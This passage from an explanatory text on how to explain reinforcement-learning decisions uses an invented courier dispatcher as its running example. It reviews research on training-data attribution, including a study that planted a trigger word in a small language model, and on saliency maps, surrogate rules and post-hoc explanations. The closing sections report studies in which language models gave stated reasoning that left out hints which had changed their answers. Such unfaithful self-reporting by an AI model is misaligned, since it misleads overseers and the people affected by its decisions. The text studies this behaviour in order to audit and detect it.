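They then looked at 47 decisions made shortly before one of the altered agents failed, where the original agent would have acted differently. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that the original agent needed to prefer its own action. When they removed or neutralised that group, the agent switched to the failing agent's action in 46 of the 47 cases. A single experience was enough for 25 of the decisions.

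In one example, the agent chose to steer left and brake where the failing agent drove straight on and accelerated. The search led to episode 435, in which driving straight on in the same situation had taken the car off the road. That update lowered the value of going straight from 41.65 to 32.53. The lead of the agent's choice over the alternative depends on what the replay does with this one update:

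| Treatment of the update from episode 435 | Lead of "left and brake" over "straight and accelerate" |
|---|---|
| Kept | 6.14 |
| Kept without its penalty | 0.48 |
| Removed | −1.49 |

The penalty accounts for 5.66 of the difference between keeping and removing the update. The other 1.97 comes from the rest of the reward and the end of the episode. Without the penalty, the agent would have made the same choice, but only narrowly. A comparable answer for courier B might include the late deliveries that lowered the dispatcher's rating of long approaches, and how much of the drop came from the speed score.

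These explanations have limits. On the full task, the two best actions typically differed in value by only 0.009, so small changes could easily reverse the choice. Removing the same number of bad experiences elsewhere in the table never changed the decision, but that is expected when the table's entries are separate. The bad experiences were not always the only reason for a choice. In 26 cases the agent had also tried the alternative action in the same situation without incident, and removing those ordinary experiences changed the decision in six of the 26.

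The situations also lay on the failing agents' routes, which the original agent seldom followed. In a further test, Irfan and colleagues let a failing agent drive up to the decision and then handed control to the original agent. The original agent reached the goal in three of nine cases. In the other six, the handover came too late to keep the car on the road. When they removed the experiences that explained the decision from the original agent's training, it reached the goal in none of the nine cases.

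All these results describe the effects of editing a fixed log. If training were rerun without the accident in episode 435, the agent might keep driving straight, have a similar accident in a later episode, and end up with much the same policy.

### Estimates for neural networks

A neural network uses the same parameters for many situations instead of keeping a separate entry for each. Each update, usually computed from a batch of records, changes many of these parameters, so removing one record slightly alters every later calculation. To measure each record's effect exactly, an investigator would have to repeat the rest of the training without that record. Researchers therefore estimate the effect from *gradients*, which measure how quickly a quantity changes as each parameter increases.

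In an invented network with two parameters, the probability of an offer to courier B rises at a rate of 2 with the first parameter and falls at a rate of 1 with the second. One training record raises the parameters by 0.5 and 0.2. Its score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the positive sign means that it made the offer more likely. Another record lowers the first parameter by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.4, so its score is −1.0 and it made the offer less likely.

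#### One round at a time

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, applied this idea to *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, the current policy fills a buffer with new records, and the algorithm trains on them before collecting the next buffer. A record contains the observation, action, reward and logarithm of the propensity. It also contains two estimates: the value of the situation and the *advantage*, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average in that situation. The score for record *zᵢ* is

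$$I_i=\sum_j \nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla L(\theta_j,z_i)$$

The sum covers the training steps in that round that used the record. *L* is the objective the algorithm tries to increase, *θⱼ* is the parameters at step *j*, and *f* is the quantity the investigator wants to explain. For courier B, *f* could be the log probability of an offer to B in the situation at 18:42. For questions about performance, Hu and colleagues use a stand-in for the return as *f*.

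In one study, the most harmful training records had inaccurate advantage estimates. The researchers checked the estimates in FrozenLake, a grid game in which the agent has to avoid holes, against many simulated continuations of the game. For a large share of the harmful records, the estimate had the wrong sign, so training encouraged a bad move or discouraged a good one. An auditor who examined only the rewards would miss this error, because a reward can be correct while the estimate derived from it is wrong.

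In a motorway simulation, they also traced how an agent learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of traffic. Later, the influential records came from similar situations, with a vehicle close ahead. Near the end, most scores were close to zero and consisted mainly of noise. An investigator who scored only the last round before a complaint might therefore miss earlier feedback that had shaped the behaviour.

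Hu and colleagues used the scores to remove harmful records before each update. Across their test environments, the agent then needed 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds to match ordinary training, whereas removing records at random made training worse. But their method covers only a single round, and they acknowledge that the scores cannot be clearly interpreted as showing what would have happened otherwise. If the rainy weeks affected the dispatcher several rounds before policy 31, scores for the latest buffer would not show that effect.

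#### Following an update through later rounds

A later paper from an overlapping team extends the estimate across rounds. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, whose lead author is not the Liu of the CartPole study, start from the rerun effect of removing one record from one update. They then approximate it without retraining, by tracking the difference that the removal would make to the parameters. In simplified form, each update in a later round changes this difference as follows:

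$$\Delta_j=A_j\Delta_{j-1}+B_j\Delta_0$$

Here Δ₀ is the difference at the start of the round, and Δⱼ is the difference after update *j*. The term with *A* covers the *optimisation effect*, in which the same data push a slightly different network in a slightly different direction. The term with *B* covers the *sampling effect*, which arises because a slightly different policy would have collected different data for the round. Multiplying the final difference by the gradient of the outcome gives the record's score. One backward pass through the saved training history is enough to calculate every record's score.

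Whether a record seems helpful or harmful can depend on how many rounds are considered. In LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft, Liu and colleagues found that some records that steadied the craft seemed harmful after one round but proved helpful over several.

To test the estimator, researchers removed sets of records, retrained with newly collected data, and compared the predicted effects with the actual ones. The results are rank correlations, where 1 means the predicted and actual rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Ant and HalfCheetah are simulated walking robots.

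| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| Gradient comparison alone | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Optimisation effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Optimisation and sampling effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

The new estimator did better than a plain gradient comparison, but its correlation of about 0.2 is still weak. It would be a poor basis for telling courier B that one particular delivery was responsible.

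Including the sampling effect made almost no difference. This agrees with Rege's result for small learning rates, but the test covered only two consecutive rounds, so the changed policy had only one chance to collect different data. Liu and colleagues also prove that the sampling effect stays relatively small when the learning rate falls over time. They caution that it may be larger in other settings, and for the greedy dispatcher it accounts for the whole effect.

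With training data filtered by these scores over windows of up to five rounds, agents needed on average over 40 per cent fewer rollouts, or newly collected episodes, to match ordinary training on six tasks. Training still took longer overall on two of the tasks because of the extra computation. The reduction in rollouts shows that the scores are useful to a developer selecting data in bulk. Explaining one decision requires more accurate scores, because an error in a single score can put the blame on the wrong experience.

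### A test with a known cause

Researchers can check an attribution method properly only if they already know which feedback taught the behaviour. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, therefore planted a behaviour in a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model learned to produce the invented word "QZXBT" whenever a prompt contained another invented word, "frobnitz". A short warm-up with ten examples introduced this association, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it. During the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, half of the model's answers were eligible for a large bonus, which they earned if they contained "QZXBT". A good attribution method should find the answers that earned this bonus.

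In a similar earlier experiment, Nautiyal confirmed that the boosted answers mattered. In three runs, models retrained without those answers showed the behaviour on 7, 3 and 6 fewer of the 20 test prompts. Removing an equal number of other answers, chosen at random, made no difference in any run. The bonus applied throughout training in that experiment, so the result supports the cause in the main study only indirectly. It is still the most direct evidence here because it compares trained models instead of scores.

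#### Gradient size as a rival explanation

The main study tested several gradient methods and measured their precision, the share of each method's top-ranked answers that had earned the bonus. As a control, Nautiyal ranked answers by gradient size alone, without using any information about the behaviour.

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
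| Gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The methods reached a precision of four times chance, but the control did slightly better in two of the three runs. The training algorithm explains this result. It compares four answers to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from them if all four have the same reward. The bonus created differences between answers, so training steps that contained boosted answers tended to have larger gradients. The methods had mostly found the steps in which the model was learning, which is much less informative than finding the answers that taught it the behaviour.

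Within the early steps that changed the model, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance, as did a random ranking. This was largely unavoidable because the software saved only one combined gradient per step, which all the answers in that step shared.

#### Verdicts that changed between samples

Nautiyal next calculated a separate gradient for each answer. The logs stored hashes of the original answers instead of their text, and a gradient can't be calculated from a hash. Nautiyal therefore had to use new answers from a saved checkpoint and could not examine the answers used to train the model.

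Another problem with these new answers was that the model by then produced "QZXBT" in most of its answers to the relevant prompts, so answers without it were unusual for the model. A simple measure of fluency, the average probability the model gave to each piece of its text, identified the planted behaviour at least as well as any gradient method tested on the same answers.

After correcting for fluency, Nautiyal measured how often each method ranked an answer with the planted word above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. A method based on the gradient's direction scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in the three runs, while one based on the gradient's size scored 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. When Nautiyal generated a fresh set of answers from the second run's checkpoint and changed nothing else, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, too close to 0.5 to distinguish from guessing.

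The gradient of the planted word itself was more consistent. It pointed in the expected direction in all three runs, provided that Nautiyal defined this direction from the word's use in real answers. Over a whole answer, the signal from one word gets lost among the others. Checking the gradients of single words may help with behaviours that appear in a few identifiable words, but a preference for nearby couriers has no such marker. An ordinary text search could also have found the planted word easily, so the experiment tests the methods but doesn't show a case where anybody would need them.

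The study covers one small model and one training algorithm, but it gives an auditor good reason to ask an operator for more than a single attribution score. The operator should show that the attribution method beats a ranking by gradient size, and that the result holds across several training runs and answer samples.

### What attribution needs from the log

A log that is adequate for checking a decision may be inadequate for tracing its cause. The decision and feedback records for order 7731 identify the policy version and the update that used the reward. An investigator who wants to recompute that update needs the following as well:

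| What the operator keeps | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Starting parameters and regular checkpoints | To begin a replay shortly before the suspected feedback |
| Full content of every training record | To recompute an update with the record removed or changed |
| Order and grouping of records, step sizes and the optimiser's internal state | To repeat each update exactly |
| Reward components, safety labels and advantage estimates | To remove a penalty but keep the event, and to find misjudged actions |
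| Source of each action | To separate the learner's choices from those of a teacher or supervisor |
| Propensities and the update code | To estimate a rerun from logged data where that is possible |
| Interruptions and restarts | To avoid mixing records from different runs |

The safety labels need their own field because the reward may not reveal a safety event. In the version of FrozenLake that Irfan and colleagues used, falling into a hole earns 0, the same as an ordinary step. Restarts can also mislead an investigator. One of Nautiyal's training runs silently continued from an earlier, interrupted attempt and mixed both sets of checkpoints. The run looked normal until a check on the number of answers revealed the problem.

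If the platform keeps only a sample of its training records, or deletes their content after a few months and keeps only the hashes, a replay cannot reproduce the policy even before the investigator removes anything. The feedback behind a preference may also be much older than the disputed decision. Attribution would therefore require the platform to store training records for as long as it uses any policy that learned from them. It could reduce the intrusion on couriers' privacy by storing only the numbers that entered the network, such as distances and waiting times, without couriers' names.

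With such a log, an investigator could start from a checkpoint saved before the rainy weeks and replay every update. The result should match policy 31; if it doesn't, something is missing from the log and further replays will be unreliable. After a match, the investigator can remove the speed component from the rainy weeks' rewards and replay the updates again. If the probability of an offer to B at 18:42 then rose from 0.20 to, say, 0.35, that would show that, on this log, the rainy weeks' speed scores reduced B's chance of an offer.

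If the probability stays at 0.20, the rainy weeks may still be responsible. They may have led the dispatcher to stop offering long approaches, so it collected little evidence about them in the dry weeks that followed. Replaying the log cannot restore offers that were never made. To find out what the dispatcher would have learned from them, the platform would need a realistic simulator or a new trial in which a retrained dispatcher makes such offers to real couriers.

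## Explanations computed after the decision

Replaying months of training is slow, and running a new trial with real couriers is slower. A platform that has to answer courier B is more likely to load policy 31, feed it the observation logged at 18:42, and run a separate program to identify the factors that seem to have mattered. The result is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a decision that a separate method produces afterwards.

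### Faithful explanations and acceptable ones

The *faithfulness* of an explanation is how closely it reflects what produced the decision. Suppose the platform tells B that courier A was closer to the restaurant. A was four minutes away and B was nine, so the statement is true, and most people would accept distance as a reason. But if the policy passed over B because B had turned down several offers last week, the explanation is unfaithful. It is only a justification, a reason that makes the decision acceptable whether or not it affected the decision.

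A faithful explanation may also reveal an unacceptable reason for the decision. If the policy counted offers that B turned down while ill, B would have good grounds for a complaint, but only if the platform disclosed this.

An investigator with access to the policy can check the claim about distance by changing B's distance from nine minutes to four and running the policy again. If B's probability of an offer rises well above 0.20, distance mattered. If it stays the same, distance may still have mattered, because the nine minutes and the refused offers may each have been enough to keep the probability low. In that case, the probability rises only when the investigator changes both.

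Three families of methods produce explanations for reinforcement learning, and each needs different records:

| Method | What the operator must have kept | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | Every reward component during training; the observation and policy version | Which part of the expected reward favoured this action? |
| Saliency map | The exact observation and the policy version | Which parts of the observation affect the policy's output most? |
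| Extracted rules or trees | Many observations with the chosen actions; for some methods, the network and a simulator | Which simple rules make roughly the same choices? |

### Splitting an expected reward into parts

Many agents choose between actions by comparing *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action is the return the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train agents that keep a separate Q-value for each component of the reward. Because the reward is a sum of its components, so is the Q-value:

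$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose the dispatcher can offer courier B either a near job or a far one, and has learned these values (all invented):

| | Speed | Earnings | Cancellations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near job | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Far job | 3 | 2.5 | −2 | 3.5 |
| Difference | +2 | −1.5 | +1 | +1.5 |

The near job has the higher total, and the bottom row shows why. Three differences are easy to read, but the reward for an agent that played the video game Dota 2 had more than ten components. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which contains the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. With Δ for the difference in each component and *d* for the total size of the disadvantages, it is the smallest set *M* for which

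$$\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

The near job's only disadvantage is earnings, so *d* is 1.5. The advantage of 2 for speed is sufficient alone, but the advantage of 1 for cancellations would not be. The explanation also includes the *critical disadvantages*, which show why every advantage in the set is necessary. The method removes the smallest advantage from the set, then finds the fewest disadvantages that outweigh what is left. Nothing is left without speed, so earnings is the critical disadvantage. The full explanation is that the dispatcher preferred the near job for its speed, despite lower expected earnings for the courier.

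#### Values that describe a different policy

A component value is useful only if it reflects what the agent will actually do next. In an earlier method called HRA, each component's value is calculated as if the agent will afterwards do whatever is best for that component alone. The speed value would be calculated as if the dispatcher will consider only speed, and the earnings value as if it will consider only earnings. No dispatcher can do both, so the sum of the values is generally too high.

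Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action with the highest total in the next situation and update every component on the assumption that the agent will take it. They prove that this leads to the correct component values when the agent stores them in a table, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

They compared the methods in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure, where they could calculate the correct values. Their own method came close to those values, even with a simple network, but HRA did not. The HRA agent stopped directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended. Its component values predicted extra gold from any move that kept the episode going. The agent acted on those predictions, so the decomposition explained its choice faithfully, but it would have misled anyone who read it as a forecast of what the agent would collect.

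In LunarLander, the method revealed a problem with the reward. Designers often add *shaping rewards*, small rewards that guide learning, such as a bonus for getting closer to the landing pad. Near the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the explanations consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, and the crash penalty hardly influenced the agent's choice. A developer would want to know this because shaping rewards are only a means to a safe landing.

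#### What the totals hide

Each component value combines everything the agent expects from now on. The far job's earnings value of 2.5 might come from the pay for that trip, or from a busy suburb where the courier would find more work afterwards. The explanation is the same either way, although B might want to dispute a prediction about the suburb. The explanation also does not show which experiences led to the prediction. As Irfan and colleagues note, reward decomposition measures how much all penalties together contributed to a preference, but does not trace them to particular events in the log.

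The values of rejected actions can be unreliable. If a dispatcher had never offered far jobs, the values 3, 2.5 and −2 would be guesses. If a policy produces probabilities without using Q-values, an analyst has to train a separate model to estimate the components, and the explanation then depends on how well that model describes the policy.

### Highlighting what the policy responds to

A *saliency map* scores each part of the observation by how strongly it affects the policy's output. For an agent that plays a video game from the screen, the map is a coloured overlay on the image. Some methods calculate the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, while others blur a small region or mask an object and measure how much the output changes.

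The dispatcher's observation is a list of numbers, so an analyst can change one number at a time. Suppose moving B from nine minutes away to four raises B's probability of an offer from 0.20 to 0.45, while cutting B's idle time from 40 minutes to 10 lowers it only to 0.18 (invented figures). In this situation, the policy responds more to distance than to idle time. Such a test can also distinguish policies that produce identical logs but pass over B for different reasons.

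However, the altered observation has to be possible. A courier who finished a job a minute ago cannot have been idle for 40 minutes, and the policy's response to that impossible input may have little to do with its real decisions. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) makes the same objection to blurring or masking pixels, which produces images that the game never would.

#### Testing the maps

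Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims that relied on saliency maps as evidence about agents. In 40 of them, researchers used a map to explain the agent's behaviour, but they supported only three claims with further experiments. Some claims could not be tested, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

They then ran their own tests of three explanations, altering the state of the game instead of the pixels so that every image was one the game could produce.

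In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A popular explanation of how agents play is that they learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel. If this is right, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other, so its strength depended on the tunnel's location.

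In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. An analyst who saw only the saliency maps could not have told the successful agent from the failing ones.

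The maps also seemed to highlight enemies near the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for them. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one of the five enemies showed a modest correlation of −0.275 between distance and saliency, as this would predict. When the researchers moved that enemy closer or further away, the correlation was −0.028, and it was also close to zero for the other four. Moving the enemies gives better evidence because in ordinary play other features of the game may change along with an enemy's distance.

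The tests cover two games and one type of agent, so they do not show that saliency maps are always wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing these by experiment. For the dispatcher, an analyst could swap A and B in the list of free couriers without changing any facts about them. If the offer then went to B, the policy would be responding to a courier's place in the list. A map that highlights A's entry could easily make this look like a preference for A's short distance.

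### Replacing the network with rules

Another way to explain a network is to train a simpler model, called a *surrogate*, to imitate it, and then read the surrogate. A common choice is a *decision tree*, a series of questions such as whether the courier is within six minutes of the restaurant. Each path through the questions ends in an action.

#### Trees that imitate a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable reinforcement learning via policy extraction*, introduced a widely used method called VIPER. It works as follows:

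1. Run the trained network and record the situations it meets and the actions it chooses.
2. Train a decision tree to predict those actions.
3. Let the tree make the decisions and record the situations that result.
4. Look up what the network would have done in those situations, add the answers to the data and train a new tree.
5. Repeat the last two steps, then keep the best tree.

Running the tree is necessary because its mistakes lead to situations the network never encountered. A tree trained only on the network's log would have no examples of how to recover from them.

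VIPER also gives more weight to the decisions that matter most. *MAVIPER* (2022), which adapts the method to several agents, defines a situation's weight as the network's expected return minus the Q-value of the worst action. In the courier example, that is 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. If the two jobs had values of 5 and 4.9, the weight would be 0.1, and VIPER would select that situation one-fifteenth as often. For networks without Q-values, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* uses the logarithms of the action probabilities instead, which a full decision record contains.

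The resulting trees performed as well as the original networks on a version of the video game Pong, a simpler game based on it, and CartPole. Because the trees are simple, Bastani and colleagues could also prove some properties of the trees, for instance that one never loses the simpler game.

These proofs apply to the trees. If an operator uses a tree to make decisions, the tree's path to a decision is the reason for it. If the operator keeps using the network and shows the tree to a regulator, the explanation is only as good as the match between the tree and the network. Neither equal scores nor similar rules establish that match. The rules for Liu's two CartPole networks never conflicted, yet the networks chose the same push only about half the time.

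A tree can agree with the dispatcher in most decisions and still be wrong about the ones that matter. Suppose it agrees in 97 per cent of decisions, and 3 per cent of decisions involve couriers who have waited more than half an hour (invented figures). The tree could be wrong about every one of those couriers, including B.

#### Rules learned from the log

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from logged observations and actions without examining the network. *Inductive logic programming* searches for a short set of logical rules that fits a set of examples. The analyst first chooses the terms the rules may use, such as "a requested shelf lies to the north". Each example contains the situation, the action the agent took and the actions it didn't take.

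Veronese and colleagues ran one of their tests in a simulated warehouse where two agents fetch shelves. A typical rule was that an agent carrying nothing should move forward if a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. This rule is easy to read and makes sense. To measure how well the rules matched the agents, they calculated an *activation rate*, the share of an agent's actions that the rules also called for. For the complete set of rules, the rate rose from about 8 per cent early in training to almost 30 per cent at the end.

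The paper describes the overall rate as the sum of the rates for individual actions, which could exceed 100 per cent, so the exact meaning of 30 per cent is unclear. Whether it is a sum or an average, the rules missed most of what the agents did, so their faithfulness is low even though they sound convincing.

A high activation rate would not be enough either, because the formula does not penalise a rule for applying when the agent did something else. Suppose the dispatcher offers the near job in 70 of 100 decisions. The rule "always offer the near job" would have an activation rate of 100 per cent for that action, although it is wrong in the other 30 decisions. An auditor should therefore also check how often the agent followed a rule when it applied.

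Veronese and colleagues also tested the warehouse rules on larger and harder versions of the task. Activation rates generally fell, especially in the larger warehouse, although the rules for loading a shelf still matched well. A courier platform that expands to a new city could not assume its old rules still describe the policy.

Several sets of rules can describe the same behaviour. As training went on, the rules for the two warehouse agents called for increasingly similar actions, but their wording remained almost as different. An auditor who compared only the wording would have concluded that the agents disagreed. Policies that act alike for different internal reasons, such as those Gross and colleagues found, can also yield the same rules, which could lead an auditor to conclude that their internal reasons are the same.

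The main advantage of this approach is that an outside investigator can use it with the log alone. But the rules can only contain facts that the analyst included. If the terms cover distance and waiting time but not refused offers, the rules will explain B's case by distance or waiting time, or not explain it at all.

### How researchers evaluate explanations

According to Veronese and colleagues, researchers have mostly evaluated explanations of reinforcement learning with user studies. *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), for example, tested saliency maps and reward decomposition on people without expertise in the field. Such studies measure how well people understand an explanation, but people can understand an explanation that misrepresents how the system made its decision.

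Irfan and colleagues tested the explanations in their driving study more directly, by changing the training data. Such tests can show that an explanation predicts the wrong alternative, names experiences that are no more important than others, or concerns a choice with no practical effect.

Their smaller examples show why the effect on behaviour needs a separate check. In Taxi, where the agent picks up and drops off passengers, removing the bad experiences changed the agent's preferred action in one situation, but it drove exactly as before because that situation was not on its route. In MountainCar, where the agent has to get a car up a hill, the decision under study stayed the same, but the agents later took different paths. These examples are only illustrations because each game had one training run. They suggest that B should ask about the whole forty minutes, since an explanation of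 the choice at 18:42 may explain little about the rest of the evening.

### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the provider and the recipient have opposed interests. Their standard example is a bank that refuses a loan, but a platform answering courier B is in much the same position. The argument runs as follows:

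1. People want an explanation so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. A false explanation is no use for any of these purposes.
2. The provider expects the recipient to use the explanation against it, so it has an incentive to give one that the recipient can't contest.
3. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody has a standard against which to check the explanation.
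4. The provider can therefore choose from many plausible explanations and pick one that suits it.
5. An examiner could check whether an explanation fits the model by querying the model. But an examiner who can do that can test the model directly and no longer needs the explanation.

They conclude that explanations of single decisions are useless at best in such cases. At worst, they make an arbitrary decision look objective.

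The evidence is strongest that providers can choose which explanation to give. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction of one person's income. One method gave a lot of weight to age, while another ranked capital gains highest. On medical data, two models made the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, but the explanations could differ even in those cases. For each person in a set of credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different changes that would have reversed the decision, and a lender could truthfully mention any of them.

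All these experiments used models that make one prediction from a table of personal data. Explaining a dispatcher's decisions involves further choices, such as how to group the reward components. In the near and far jobs, speed alone was a sufficient explanation. Suppose the platform divides speed into "approach" and "drop-off", each with an advantage of 1. Three components now have an advantage of 1, and any two of them together outweigh the 1.5 for earnings. Juozapaitis and colleagues break such ties alphabetically, so the explanation becomes approach and cancellations, even though the policy and its total values have not changed.

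The claim that no true reason exists is more open to dispute. A specific question, such as whether B would have had a better chance at four minutes' distance, has a definite answer that anyone with the policy can check. However, there is no unique way to combine many such answers into a single statement, such as "distance contributed 60 per cent". The platform can also mislead B with true answers if it mentions distance and leaves out the refused offers.

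A regulator could limit the platform's choice of explanation by fixing the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data in advance. The platform could also compute the explanation at the time of the decision and include it in the hash chain, which would stop it from choosing a more convenient one after a complaint. Even with both measures, the platform could still choose among models that perform equally well but produce different explanations.

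Explanations are probably still useful when an examiner can query the model. The examiner has to choose which queries to run, and a saliency map or a set of rules may suggest where to look. Bordt and colleagues accept that these methods are useful for debugging and research, where everybody wants the right answer, and an examiner who generates the explanations independently is in a similar position. B, who has no access to the model, still depends on what the platform provides.

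### Policies that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, organisations should stop explaining black-box models and use interpretable ones instead. An operator could replace the network with a surrogate that always agreed with it, but a surrogate that sometimes disagrees is wrong in some cases, and the person who receives the explanation can't tell which. Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models have to be less accurate. VIPER's trees support her view for a few small games, but not for a platform that dispatches thousands of couriers.

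One difficulty is that VIPER can produce trees with too many branches for a person to follow unaided, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. A computer can still list the conditions that led to an action, but most people expect more from an interpretable policy. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than those of an earlier method, but still larger than their performance requires.

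Readable rules also depend on correct inputs. For agents that learn from images, recent interpretable methods often use a neural network to identify the objects in the picture and then apply readable rules to them. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, the decision will be wrong even though the rules are clear. The dispatcher has less of this problem because distances and waiting times are already meaningful numbers, though it may rely on another network's estimate of when the food will be ready.

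Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate than post-hoc explanations, but they knew of no research that had tested this between parties with opposing interests. They also warn that requiring interpretable models could hold back innovation. An operator could still choose training data and inputs that serve its own interests, and an interpretable policy would only partly reveal those choices.

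A readable policy would still help courier B a great deal. Suppose the dispatcher were a small decision tree with the rule "offer the job to the nearest courier, unless another has waited more than 45 minutes". B, who had waited 40 minutes, could see why the job went to A and check the result without special software. But to find out why the limit was 45 minutes and not 30, B would need the records of the feedback used to train the tree.

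## Whether the agent's stated reasons are its real ones

A language model can give courier B a reason in plain English, which seems as clear as a readable rule. Suppose the platform gives difficult orders to a language-model dispatcher (another invented system), which reads the same observation as policy 31, writes a few sentences and then names a courier. At 18:42, it writes that A is four minutes from the restaurant and B is nine, so A can collect the food while it is hot. It then offers the job to A, and the log stores the sentences in a field called "rationale". Both distances are correct, but they may not have affected the choice of courier.

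### Three kinds of rationale

An operator can fill the rationale field with text the model wrote before it acted, text it wrote later when asked, or text from a second model that imitates human explanations. In each case, an investigator can ask whether a different reason would have led to a different offer.

Text written before the action may have influenced it. Each word a language model writes depends on everything before it, so the sentence about distance was part of the input when the model named a courier. To test its influence, an investigator can rewrite the sentence to put both couriers four minutes away, leave the observation unchanged and let the model continue. If the probability of an offer to B rises from 0.20 to 0.50 (invented figures), the sentence influenced the choice. If the probability stays the same, the choice of A was probably determined before the sentence was written.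 Changing B's distance in the observation, as an investigator could do with policy 31, separately tests the influence of the distance itself.

If B's adviser asks the model on Saturday why A got the job, the reply cannot change Friday's offer. In a new session, the model has no memory of the decision and only the log to work from, so it composes a reason much as an outsider would. That reason may still be right, and the investigator can check it by making the same change to B's distance. Later questions can also produce useful information. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, *monitors* (models that read an agent's output and look for misbehaviour) did better when they could also read the agent's reasoning in response to follow-up questions.

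Researchers developed the technique of imitating human explanations for use with agents that could not write. In 2018, Upol Ehsan and colleagues recorded people explaining their moves aloud as they played the video game Frogger. They trained a network to turn a game situation and an agent's action into the kind of explanation a human player would give, and in 2019 they studied how people reacted to such explanations. For the dispatcher, a network like this would receive only the observation and the offer to A, so two policies that passed over B for different reasons would get the same explanation, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

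Some language model providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, written by another model. An operator who stores this summary should label it as one, because it may leave out the sentence an investigator needs.

### Planting a hint

Researchers call the text a model writes before its answer its *chain of thought*. A common test of its faithfulness has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
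2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often its reasoning mentions the hint.

As an invented example, suppose the model switches its answer on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those cases, a rate of 25 per cent. If four of those switches would have happened by chance, the hint caused only about 36, and the rate is nearer 28 per cent.

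For the dispatcher, the hint could be a note in its input that the shift manager likes courier A. If A then gets more offers but distance is still the only reason given, the stated reasoning omits something that affected the decision.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then often chose A on new questions even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises this and similar work as evidence that a chain of thought is often a rationalisation.

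Those models had not learned to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested models that had. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggested answer, an answer in the question's metadata and a message offering an answer obtained without authorisation. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. When the team used reinforcement learning to reward the use of hints, the models used them more often but did not become more likely to mention them.

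Some later results are higher. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 reasoning models that anyone can download and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer:

| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.3% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

An operator who stored only the final answers would miss the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. Storing the reasoning as well would reduce that to about one in eight.

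*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study by Young in which 12 such models mentioned the hints at rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Studies use different hints and different standards for what counts as a mention, so the higher figures do not prove that models have become more likely to disclose hints.

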